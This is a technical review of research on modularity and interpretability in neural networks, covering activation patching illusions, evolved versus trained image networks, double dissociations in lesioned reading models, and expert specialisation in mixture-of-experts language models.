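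Defenders of activation methods have three main replies. The first is that experimenters can intervene on the activations, and if removing a direction changes the output as expected, the model must be using it. The critics accept that this test rules out directions with no effect, but point out that a direction merely close to the right one would also pass.

Another defence is that a description can be useful even if it divides things differently from how the model does. Someone who monitors a model for red squares may not care whether it stores "red" and "square" separately. Critics answer that the same argument would justify using individual neurons, which together contain all the information in the layer. They add that a decomposition is meant to find the divisions that matter to the computation.

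Defenders also propose adding information about later layers, for instance by using gradients or by training a decomposition to preserve the model's final output. Critics think this concedes their point that activations alone are not enough. The same reasoning motivated methods such as VPD, which start from the parameters. But parameters alone are not enough either, because the same weights can be safe on one set of inputs and dangerous on another.

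The objection is strong against the retrieval results. Any layer that preserves enough information about an image might allow a linear map to sort images by content and style, whether or not the model relies on that division. The objection is much weaker against the recurrent networks, where removing a subspace stopped the network from performing one task but not the other.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

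Interventions can mislead too. Many studies use activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. To patch a single direction v, given as a vector of length 1, the experimenter changes the receiving activations h to

h + ((h′ − h)·v) v

where h′ comes from the other run. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains v so that the patch changes the output in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can succeed by using a route that the model normally leaves idle.

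Their toy network has one input x and three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x). The output is 2h<sub>2</sub> + h<sub>3</sub>, which equals x. The first neuron is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have transferred the value of x, but the third neuron still holds 1. The patch moved information from the disconnected neuron into the dormant neuron.

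Ablation can have the same problem. If a disconnected neuron holds 1 and a dormant one holds 0, removing the direction (0.71, 0.71) changes (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). The dormant neuron now affects the output, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the ablation removed something the model needed.

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 small. Given a text in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, the model predicts "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work found that some attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal. The researchers used DAS to learn a direction for the signal in two places: the hidden neurons of the eighth layer's feedforward block and the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each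 patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the intended effect.

| Patched part | Feedforward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the component that later weights read | 14% | 128% |
| Only the component that they ignore | 0% | 14% |

In the feedforward block, replacing only the learned direction has a large effect, even though replacing the entire block slightly strengthens the correct answer. Removing the component that the next weights ignore also eliminates most of the effect. In the residual stream, replacing the learned direction has roughly the same effect as replacing everything, and Makelov and colleagues consider the direction largely faithful to the model's computation. A longer version of the paper, also called *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking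 for?* (2023), reports a slightly stronger illusion for subspaces with 100 dimensions, so the illusion is not limited to single directions.

They expect the problem to be common wherever a feedforward block lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Some of the block's neurons vary with the signal it receives, and the block can also write to the direction that the later component reads, even if it normally doesn't. DAS can then find a subspace that combines these two properties. They therefore recommend patching the residual stream, which information cannot bypass as easily, and checking results with evidence other than the change in output.

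Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They show that removing the ignored component, as a test, can reject a correct direction. In the toy network, the third neuron carries the signal, and patching it changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching only the component of that direction that affects the output changes it to just 1.8, so the test makes the correct direction look illusory.

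That result depends on leaving the shortened component at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so in this network the test cannot distinguish the two with or without that step. Comparing the patch with each neuron's normal activity does distinguish them.

Wu and colleagues also note that the direction in the feedforward block reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They interpret the 4.2% result as a failure to find anything. This is a fair criticism of that experiment, but Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to change facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the city in which the model places the Eiffel Tower. The learned directions often changed the fact, while replacing the whole block had almost no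 effect. Such a patch also has an equivalent edit to the weights, so editing a fact in a layer doesn't show that the layer stored it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when a change in activations is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part sum, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. Suppose the activations for two inputs differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching everything has an effect of 1. The most effective single direction to patch lies between (1, 0) and (1, 1) and has an effect of about 1.21, while patching the perpendicular direction has an effect of about −0.21.

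The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects, so DAS selects such directions. On almost all of the tasks that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested, the directions it found just before the output had a larger effect than patching everything. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole patch instead. By this standard, even the 141% for the faithful direction in GPT-2 small is partly a product of training, since patching the whole residual stream gives only 124%.

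Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a learned map can even make two unrelated concepts appear connected. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections. A map that combines this neuron with the direction for singular and plural verbs makes the subject's gender appear to determine the choice between "is" and "are". In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, they found such false features in trained models, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

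This matters for attempts to replace retrieval with intervention in language models. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) trains separate DAS subspaces for reporting and for reasoning, and finds a double dissociation between them. It compares the learned subspaces with random ones, and argues that one would not expect an overfitted direction to produce a double dissociation. But random subspaces are a weak control for this error, because they have no training objective that could combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

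The maps for the recurrent networks are less likely to reflect an illusion, because Saha and colleagues trained the maps to read out answers, not to maximise the effect of an ablation. Some risk remains because they used selective damage to choose among versions of the map. One could test this directly by checking whether ablation produces activations that the network never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless activations of this kind from those that change what the network does, so finding one is a reason to investigate further, not proof of an illusion.

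## What a network's outputs can show about its modularity

Anyone who can query a model can test its behaviour, even without access to its parameters or activations. Such tests can establish only one of the two versions of behavioural modularity.

In the first version, the input-output function factors into independent parts. For a network with two inputs and two outputs, this means

f(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = (f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>), f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>))

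To test this, one can vary x<sub>2</sub> and check that the first output stays the same, then vary x<sub>1</sub> and check the second output. The baseline network passes, since its outputs are 2x<sub>1</sub> and 3x<sub>2</sub>. The rotated network, which mixes the two functions in every neuron, and the shared-weight network, which computes both with the same weight, also pass. Passing the test therefore does not show how the neurons or weights are divided between the functions.

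In the second version, researchers can change one ability without changing the others. They intervene inside the model, through ablation, editing or further training for example, and measure the effect in its outputs. The result depends on the intervention they choose. In the rotated network, ablating neurons had a different effect from ablating directions. This kind of modularity is therefore never purely behavioural. A prompt telling a model not to discuss chemistry doesn't count as an intervention, because it changes the input but not how the model maps inputs to outputs.

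Neither version implies the other. The shared-weight network has only the first, since training its left output also changes the right one. A network that computes x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> in one neuron and x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> in another has only the second, because both outputs depend on both inputs, but deleting the neuron for the sum leaves the difference unchanged.

Both versions also hold only for the inputs tested. Suppose a network stores x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> in separate neurons and outputs A = 2x<sub>1</sub> and B = 3x<sub>2</sub> + max(0, x<sub>1</sub> − 10). As long as x<sub>1</sub> is at most 10, B depends only on x<sub>2</sub>, and zeroing the neuron for x<sub>1</sub> sets A to 0 without changing B. For the input (12, 1), however, B also depends on x<sub>1</sub>, and zeroing that neuron lowers B from 5 to 3.

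### Two networks that draw the same skull

Nobody can check a language model on every input, so two models that agree on all the tests may still differ elsewhere. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel gives an image that records its entire behaviour at that resolution. A hidden neuron's activations across all pixels also form an image, so the researchers could see what each neuron contributes.

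Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the software then mutated the networks that generated them to make the next generation. The networks started small and occasionally gained neurons and connections. One line of descent eventually produced an image of a skull, although there was no target image.

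The evolved skull network is an irregular graph, with connections that skip layers and neurons that use different nonlinearities, such as sine waves and bell curves. Kumar and colleagues randomised its weights and trained it to draw the skull again, but all three attempts failed. They therefore converted the network into a standard layered one that performs exactly the same computation. Where a connection skipped layers, they added neurons that copy its value from one layer to the next.

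They then trained a network with this layered design from new random weights, using gradient descent to match the skull at 256 × 256 pixels. After 100,000 steps, its image looked identical to the original. The conversion makes the comparison fairer because both networks have the same neurons and nonlinearities, and training could in principle have found the evolved weights.

The two networks' hidden neurons look very different. The evolved network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and the remaining neurons are copies. Left-right symmetry appears in its early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons show fine, irregular patterns, and the two sides of the image match only at the output layer.

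The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull and almost always breaks its symmetry. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side, but in the trained network, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem.

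The two skull networks have practically the same input-output function, so one couldn't distinguish them by testing their outputs on these pixels. They differ in which image features one can change separately, which is the second version of behavioural modularity.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate mechanisms produce the two sides of the skull, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. A network can have one fault without the other. For example, the LSTM in which Csordás and colleagues found separate weights for two sums was fractured but barely entangled. Kumar and colleagues' proposed ideal, a unified factored representation, therefore requires both reuse and separation.

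A change of basis might reveal order that isn't visible in single neurons. When the researchers redrew the trained network's activations along their principal components, the patterns looked only slightly more organised. They also changed weights along random directions, which is equivalent to rotating a layer at random and then varying one weight. The evolved network's skull stayed symmetric, while the trained network's skull again became distorted. This is good evidence that most directions in the trained network are disorderly, but a random direction would probably miss a small, clean subspace. Saha and colleagues had to train a map to find such subspaces in their networks.

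Layered networks with only ReLU neurons also developed erratic patterns that cancelled out in the final image, so the unusual nonlinearities do not explain the result either.

### From pictures to large models

The skull example shows that networks with identical outputs can have very different internals, but it is much weaker evidence about what causes the difference. Each trained network learned a single image, so its training did not reward having a weight that made the skull wink. Picbreeder's visitors repeatedly chose the mutated images they liked, which favoured networks whose mutations had appealing effects.

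The two searches also differed in that the evolved network grew gradually and without a target, and its ancestors were symmetric long before they resembled a face. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley that used the same evolutionary algorithm but set Picbreeder images as targets, and produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that having a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, although size is only an indirect measure of disorder. Kumar and colleagues also suggest training one network on many skulls to see whether it would learn that skulls are symmetric, but leave this for future work.

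The evidence is also visual, and the paper shows only selected sweeps from three images. The researchers say they chose representative sweeps that made both methods look good, and they published the full set.

Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis, supported mainly by inconsistent answers from older models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials. Given three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 every time. They take this as clear evidence that it used different mechanisms to add different kinds of object. But a model with a single mechanism for addition would make the same mistake if that mechanism received a wrong number.

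GPT-4 got these sums right. As the researchers acknowledge, it might have learned one general method, or separate methods that together cover more cases. Correct answers alone are unlikely to settle which it learned, because the computation that produced them is hidden.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in theoretical terms. It compares the set of internal changes that preserve a network's observed outputs with the smaller set that also preserves its responses to interventions. Fractured, entangled representations arise among the changes that belong only to the first set, which alter how the network responds to interventions without altering its observed outputs.

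### The inference from double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long treated brain injuries as interventions, using their effects on behaviour to infer the structure of the mind. A single impairment is weak evidence for a separate mechanism. For example, an injured knee may prevent running but not walking because running demands more of the knee, even though both use it. In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that conclusive proof requires a double dissociation between two patients with damage in different places.

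Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, argues that inferring separate modules from a double dissociation is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Separate modules would explain the pattern, but researchers have to compare that explanation with others. The inference also assumes, among other things, that damage can affect one component or pathway and leave the rest alone, as *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* spells out. Another assumption is that the brain does not reorganise itself extensively after an injury. Researchers who ablate a trained network can rule out such reorganisation by not training the network further.

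Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* defended a limited form of the inference from double dissociations to modules. Bullinaria (2005) reports in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that Shallice listed several systems without modules that can still produce double dissociations. For instance, damage to different places in the visual cortex impairs different parts of the visual field, although the cortex forms a continuous map. But Shallice saw no sign that two lesions in "a properly distributed network" could produce a strong double dissociation. Earlier counterexamples had used networks so small that single neurons acted as modules.

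In a strong double dissociation, each of two patients outperforms the other on one task. Different amounts of damage to one shared resource can produce a weaker pattern, in which each patient is better at a different task but one patient outperforms the other on both. For example, mild damage might leave one patient with 80% accuracy on task 1 and 60% on task 2, while severe damage leaves another with 20% and 40%.

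### A double dissociation without modules

The best-known counterexample comes from a network that Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, trained to read 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. The network turns letters into 98 features of meaning through a layer of ten hidden units, and a second stage turns those features into sounds. Ten "clean-up" units exchange activity with the meaning units and correct small errors in the meaning.

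Half the words were concrete, such as "rope", and half were abstract, such as "role". The researchers gave concrete words an average of 18.2 features and abstract words 4.7, on the theory that concrete words have richer meanings. They then removed random connections, making 50 lesions for each location and degree of damage.

| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
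|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to hidden units | 53% | 25% |
| 20% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 79% | 79% |
| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

The first and last rows form a strong double dissociation, because each damaged network outperforms the other on one kind of word. Their impairments resemble those of two patients, PW and CAV. PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words.

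Yet no part of the network is reserved for either kind of word. Concrete words have many features, so they strongly activate the clean-up units, which can repair errors caused by damage to the direct path from letters to meaning. Abstract words get less of this help, so the same damage impairs them more. Severe damage to the clean-up connections removes the help that concrete words rely on, but the direct path can still handle many abstract words.

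Plaut and Shallice looked for signs of this in the undamaged network. As the explanation predicts, the clean-up units were mostly close to fully on or fully off for concrete words, but stayed near the middle of their range for abstract ones. However, activity for concrete words was better organised by meaning throughout. This contradicted another prediction, that activity for abstract words might be better organised before clean-up if those words depend more on the direct path.

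David Plaut examined this result further in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) and concluded that a network's structure need not directly reveal its specialisation. He also warned against relying on single patients, because random lesions of the same size and location can have different effects.

Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two damaged pathways are not modules in the usual sense, but they contribute to different degrees to reading the two kinds of word. On this reading, the double dissociation correctly shows that the two kinds of word differ in which parameters they depend on, but it would be a mistake to conclude that one pathway reads concrete words and the other abstract words.

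The reading network may also be too small, and so not distributed enough, to test Shallice's claim. It has only ten units in each hidden and clean-up layer, and Bullinaria found that avoiding artefacts from individual neurons can require tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as a task strictly needs.

Bullinaria produced a strong double dissociation in a network with 100 hidden units and only ten inputs and outputs. The network learned some items that followed a rule and others that did not, and was trained on the exceptions about 30 times as often. This higher frequency protected the exceptions from damage, while regularity protected the rule-following items. Bullinaria could make either kind of item fail more by carefully choosing how many hidden units or connections to remove. A distributed network can therefore produce a strong double dissociation, but only when two opposing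 influences are closely balanced.

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested a version of the reading network with even less structure. It has no hidden layer or clean-up units, only connections from letters to meaning and among the meaning units. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each and removed 10% to 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the letter-to-meaning connections usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage it impaired concrete words more in some copies. Damage among the meaning units almost always impaired concrete words more.

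The first result relies on a weak test for a double dissociation, because one copy on each side is enough. Small differences in both directions are unsurprising among 100 random lesions. The second result may partly reflect the measure used, the distance between the correct features and the network's output. An output of all zeros is a distance of 4.2 from a word with 18 features but only 2.2 from a word with five, so complete failure would look like a special problem with concrete words.

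The inference can also fail when a system is modular. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically do not reveal its modules. The joint-readout network is a small example, because its separate chains fail together.

In a commentary on the debate, the cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general rule for finding modules. But even a single dissociation can be strong evidence against a theory that cannot reproduce it. One patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones, a pattern that is hard to explain with some neural network models of reading.

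## Separate parameters that do not do separate jobs

The reading network showed a double dissociation without having modules. Conversely, a network's parameters can fall into clearly separate groups whose jobs overlap.

### Two subnetworks that need to share one bit

Béna and Goodman tested how sparse the connections between two halves of a network must be before each half does its own job. In the 2025 version of their two-digit experiment, each half is a recurrent module of 25 neurons that receives only its own digit. If both digits are even or both are odd, the correct answer is the first digit. Otherwise it is the second, so for a 0 and a 3 the answer is 3. A module that can recognise its own digit therefore needs only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even. Each module has its own output, and the network's answer comes from the module with the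 largest output value.

The researchers set the fraction p of possible connections between the modules that actually exist. If each module has n neurons, there are 2n² connections inside the modules and 2pn² between them, so a share 1/(1 + p) lies inside. Random wiring with the same number of connections per neuron would put half of them inside. Q is the difference:

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1/2)(1 − p)/(1 + p)

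| p | Connections in each direction (of 625) | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.490 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

The highest possible value for two equal modules is 0.5, and researchers usually consider a network with Q above 0.4 very modular.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. For probing, they froze the trained network and trained a new classifier to name each digit from one module's activations. For ablation, they trained a classifier on both modules together and then blanked out one. The third measure was the fixed-digit correlation they had already used in 2021. They rescaled each result so that 0 means no link between a module and a digit and 1 means a perfect link, then subtracted each module's score for one digit from its score for the other. The network's specialisation is half the gap between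 the two modules' differences. Suppose a classifier names a module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 50% of the time. Since guessing gets 10% right, these become 0.94 and 0.44, a difference of 0.5. If the other module is the mirror image, its difference is −0.5, and the network scores 0.5.

On all three measures, networks with Q above 0.4 were still only weakly specialised, and the scores rose steeply just before Q reached its maximum. In 2021, Béna and Goodman had found the same pattern in modules of 100 neurons for two measures, correlation and retraining the final connections through a narrow bottleneck. Specialisation on these measures rose only when p fell below about 0.01 (Q above 0.49). The weight-mask measure rose earlier, from a Q of about 0.4.

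Modules with no connections between them would be guaranteed to specialise, because a module cannot learn about a digit it never sees. The experiment shows that this guarantee weakens quickly as connections are added. One reason is that Q counts connections, not the information they carry. Naming one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits, and a single connection that transmits a real number could in principle carry that much. With 62 connections, a module can easily pass on far more than the one bit the task requires.

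The three measures show where information about the digits is, which is not quite the same as showing what each module does. Even the ablation measure removes activations from a newly trained classifier, not from the network as it performs its own task. Béna and Goodman also found that in networks with separate outputs, one module often makes most of the decisions. That module needs information about both digits, so it counts as unspecialised, even though its job differs from that of the module that supplies it with information.

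The modules specialised more when they had fewer neurons or fewer connections between them. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and they specialised once a single module was too small to recognise both digits. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because recognising one was then usually enough to identify the other.

Specialisation also changed while the network was processing a single input. With fixed images, it dropped as soon as well-connected modules began to communicate, and then stayed level. With noisy images, it kept falling, because each further exchange helped to identify the digits. If only one digit had appeared so far, both modules specialised in that one. A trained network's specialisation score therefore depends on when the researcher measures it.

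A training penalty can also separate functions without fixing the wiring first. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* trained a recurrent network with a penalty on the information shared by two groups of its neurons. The groups took on different functions before their connections separated. Without the penalty, neurons responded to a mixture of two memory channels, even though the task kept the channels independent.

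### Penalising connections between groups

Golechha and colleagues turned their score for single layers, the share C of squared weight inside groups, into a clusterability loss. Training then minimises

prediction error − λC

where λ sets how much the grouping matters. They used four groups of equal size and assigned neurons to them arbitrarily, because starting from groups found by spectral clustering gave no lasting benefit. This kind of training can remove the connections almost completely. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every one of its components fully divided into groups.

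The researchers tested whether each group was necessary by switching it off, and whether it was sufficient by switching off all the others. In a classifier for CIFAR-10, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But groups of neurons in a normally trained network also specialised in particular classes, so the separation of the weights was not responsible for the specialisation.

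The language models showed even less sign of a division of labour. In a Gemma model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the groups hardly specialised in any category of question, with or without the clusterability loss, and the model trained with the loss performed worse. In GPT-2, the loss did make the groups less interchangeable. When any single group could make a correct prediction, usually only one or two of the four could, whereas in the ordinary model three or four often could. However, for about 80% of samples no single group in the modular GPT-2 could make the right prediction, so the difference may be mainly because each group was less capable on its own.

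The loss had a clearer effect on the size of circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, the researchers repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to recognising it, then counted the remaining parameters. On average, circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters than those in the network trained with the loss. The loss penalises only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, or about 0.4%, so removing the penalised connections cannot account for the difference, and training must have reorganised other parts of the network as well.

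Smaller circuits are easier to study, but they aren't necessarily separate, because two classes can each use few parameters and still share many of them. Only a small number of this classifier's connections were penalised, so most of it could still mix functions. This limits the conclusions we can draw about modular networks in general.

### Experts that handle many topics

Mixtures of experts have separate parameters by design. In such a transformer, each feedforward block consists of many parallel subnetworks, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router multiplies the token's activations x by a matrix to get one score per expert, and converts the scores into weights g<sub>i</sub> that add up to 1. It then keeps the k experts with the highest weights, and the output is

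y = Σ<sub>i in top k</sub> g<sub>i</sub>(x) E<sub>i</sub>(x)

where E<sub>i</sub>(x) is the output of expert i. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, only the first two experts run, and the block returns 0.64E<sub>1</sub>(x) + 0.24E<sub>2</sub>(x). Some models rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again.

Two experts in the same layer have no weights in common and no connections to each other, although they share the attention layers and the residual stream. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) compared the intuitive idea that each expert handles one subject, such as medicine or mathematics, with the alternative that each handles a collection of narrow, unrelated topics.

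They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each expert, they selected the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single topic should have all its features in one cluster. If the 20 features were assigned at random to 50 equal clusters, they would occupy 50(1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>), or about 16.6, of them on average.

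In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer and uses four per token, the average was 11.3 clusters. In OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses eight of 64, it was 10.8. Some experts responded to odd combinations, such as C++ preprocessor directives together with herbs and spices. The experts are therefore more coherent than random collections of features, but far from limited to a single topic.

The exact numbers depend on the clustering. A broad subject such as medicine could easily spread over several of 50 clusters, so a count of one is a strict standard for a medical expert. Lasy and colleagues also tested whether descriptions based on these features could predict when the router would choose an expert. On gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions scored 0.49, on a scale where perfect prediction scores 1 and always answering "yes" scores 0.26. Lists of the tokens most often sent to an expert scored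 0.30. The topics therefore explain part of the routing, but much of it remains unexplained.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why experts would mix topics. First, computations for herbs and for C++ rarely have to run on the same token, so they can share an expert's neurons without much interference, as in superposition. Second, training includes a load-balancing objective, which spreads tokens evenly so that no expert goes unused. If a batch covers only a few subjects, this objective forces the router to distribute each subject over many experts. The second reason may matter less for OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens can cover many subjects.

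Other researchers have found experts that look specialised. They have removed half of a model's experts while preserving most of its ability to write code, and have turned safety refusals on and off by ablating a small set of experts. Lasy and colleagues reply that these results show an expert is involved in a task, but not that it is used only for that task. An expert may often be active on Spanish text even though most of its activations occur on other inputs.

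### Why the router's choices are hard to read

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, trace the problem to the router's simplicity. The router only multiplies activations by a matrix, so tokens with similar activations get similar scores. Tokens with different activations may also get similar scores if they differ in directions the matrix ignores. Mathematical text and ordinary web text do tend to use different experts, but they attribute this to the model representing the two kinds of text differently.

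The pattern does not hold for individual problems. Wang and colleagues ran 60 language models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models, and compared which experts processed most of the tokens. Two language models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one language model's solutions to two different problems. Differences in how the language models write therefore affected the routing about as much as differences between the problems did.

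Unrelated texts can also activate the same experts. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon activated almost identical sets of experts while the model read them. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on one handwritten paragraph. Prediction error on prompts from four subjects rose by less than 10%, but it rose much more once the text included the model's answers. Someone who tested the removed experts only on prompts would have concluded that they did almost nothing.

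This near-complete collapse is partly specific to gpt-oss-20b, which begins its answers in a fixed format. Removing the formatting around the prompt reduced the collapse, and a model without that kind of structured reasoning did not collapse to a comparable degree.

Experts also lack separate subspaces. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) fitted a 128-dimensional subspace to the activations routed to each expert in six models. They divided the average distance between two experts' subspaces by the typical distance between an expert's subspace and those fitted to small neighbourhoods of its own tokens. If the experts divided the space cleanly, this ratio would be well above 1. The median was 0.97, so two experts' subspaces are about as far apart as an expert's subspace is from those of its own neighbourhoods.

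This overlap does not make the experts interchangeable. The subspaces of the experts that the router chose for a token captured its activations better than the subspaces of a comparable set of experts, which left a median of 28% more unexplained. Tian and colleagues also found that the lower-ranked experts in each chosen set improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, while the other 15 were inconclusive. Two experts can receive similar inputs and compute different things from them, which a comparison of input subspaces cannot detect. Pruning an expert because its subspace overlaps with another's would therefore be risky.

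### Experts that each write in one direction

Much smaller experts can have more specific effects. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained language models of about 80 million parameters with 8,192 experts in total. Each expert reads one direction of the activations and writes one direction, so they could compare an expert's output direction with the model's vocabulary to find which words it promotes. One expert promoted "before", "after" and "earlier", and another promoted European capitals.

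Interventions confirmed some of these labels. Steering the router towards an expert for time words increased the probability of such words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, including prompts about unrelated subjects. Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%. Rewriting the output direction of such an expert lowered it by 46% and had no effect on control prompts. These results are causal evidence that single experts can contribute to a recognisable kind of output.

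The evidence for specialisation across the whole model is weaker. Blocking the experts chosen for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Blocking random experts also had no effect, but this is a poor control because, with 1,024 experts per layer and about a dozen in use, a random expert would usually have been idle. Blocking other experts that were active on the prompt would have been a better comparison.

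Ternovtsii and Bilak's construction guarantees only that each expert reads and writes a single direction. They describe the experts as monosemantic by construction, or devoted to one meaning, but one direction can serve several purposes, as with VPD's subcomponents. When they inspected the experts, they found that about 15% have one clear topic and 65% mix several to a moderate degree. Most of the others absorb common tokens or turn one kind of word into another. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't claim that their results extend to larger models or larger experts.

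### Noise that makes mixing costly

In one experiment, the networks' connections did come to match the functions they computed, without anyone assigning neurons to groups. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers to compute four unrelated functions, each with its own input. During training they added random noise to every hidden neuron, with a variance proportional to |h|<sup>α</sup>, where h is the neuron's activation. The variance is the same for all neurons when α = 0, grows with activity when α = 1, roughly as in biological neurons, and grows faster when α = 2.

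Networks trained without noise or with α = 0 mixed the four functions. With α = 1 or 2, the connections separated into four groups, one per function. In a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an expected squared error of

σ² Σ<sub>j</sub> |h<sub>j</sub>|<sup>α</sup> Σ<sub>i</sub> W<sub>ij</sub>²

where σ is the strength of the noise and W<sub>ij</sub> is the weight from hidden neuron j to output i. Training can reduce this error by avoiding high activity in neurons with large outgoing weights.

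The baseline and rotated networks show why the kind of noise matters. For the input (1, 0), the baseline network's hidden activations are (2, 0), and the rotated network's are (1.41, 1.41). Each hidden neuron's squared outgoing weights add up to 1 in both networks. Leaving out σ², the errors are:

| Noise | Baseline | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| α = 1 | 2 | 2.83 |
| α = 2 | 4 | 4 |

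Only α = 1 favours the separate neurons here, and whether it does depends on the data. For the input (1, 1), the rotated network has a lower error (4.24) than the baseline network (5). This agrees with Qian and colleagues' results in linear networks, where noise with α = 2 did not separate the functions, but noise with α = 1 did when only one input at a time was nonzero.

The effect is more general with nonlinear neurons, although the researchers could not derive it exactly. It was strong with a variant of ReLU and much weaker with tanh, which flattens out at high activity. Saha and colleagues also found more specialised neurons in softplus networks than in tanh ones. Dropout counts as noise with α = 2, because setting an activation to zero causes an error as large as the activation. Dropout also separated the connections, which may help explain why it lowered the n-cut in earlier experiments.

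Qian and colleagues got the same result without noise by adding the error formula, summed over all layers, to the training loss. The connections then matched the task's structure even when the task was not fully separable. If the task first blended two of the inputs, the network blended them in its first layer and kept four separate groups afterwards. If the blending came last, the network did it in the final layer.

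### What distinguishes these cases

Béna and Goodman, like Golechha and colleagues, drew the boundaries between groups in advance and limited the connections across them. Training did not penalise two groups for learning the same thing, so duplication was a good solution whenever each group had enough capacity. Small modules specialised more because they lacked the capacity to duplicate. The noise penalty instead discourages mixing unrelated signals in one neuron, and the boundaries form during training.

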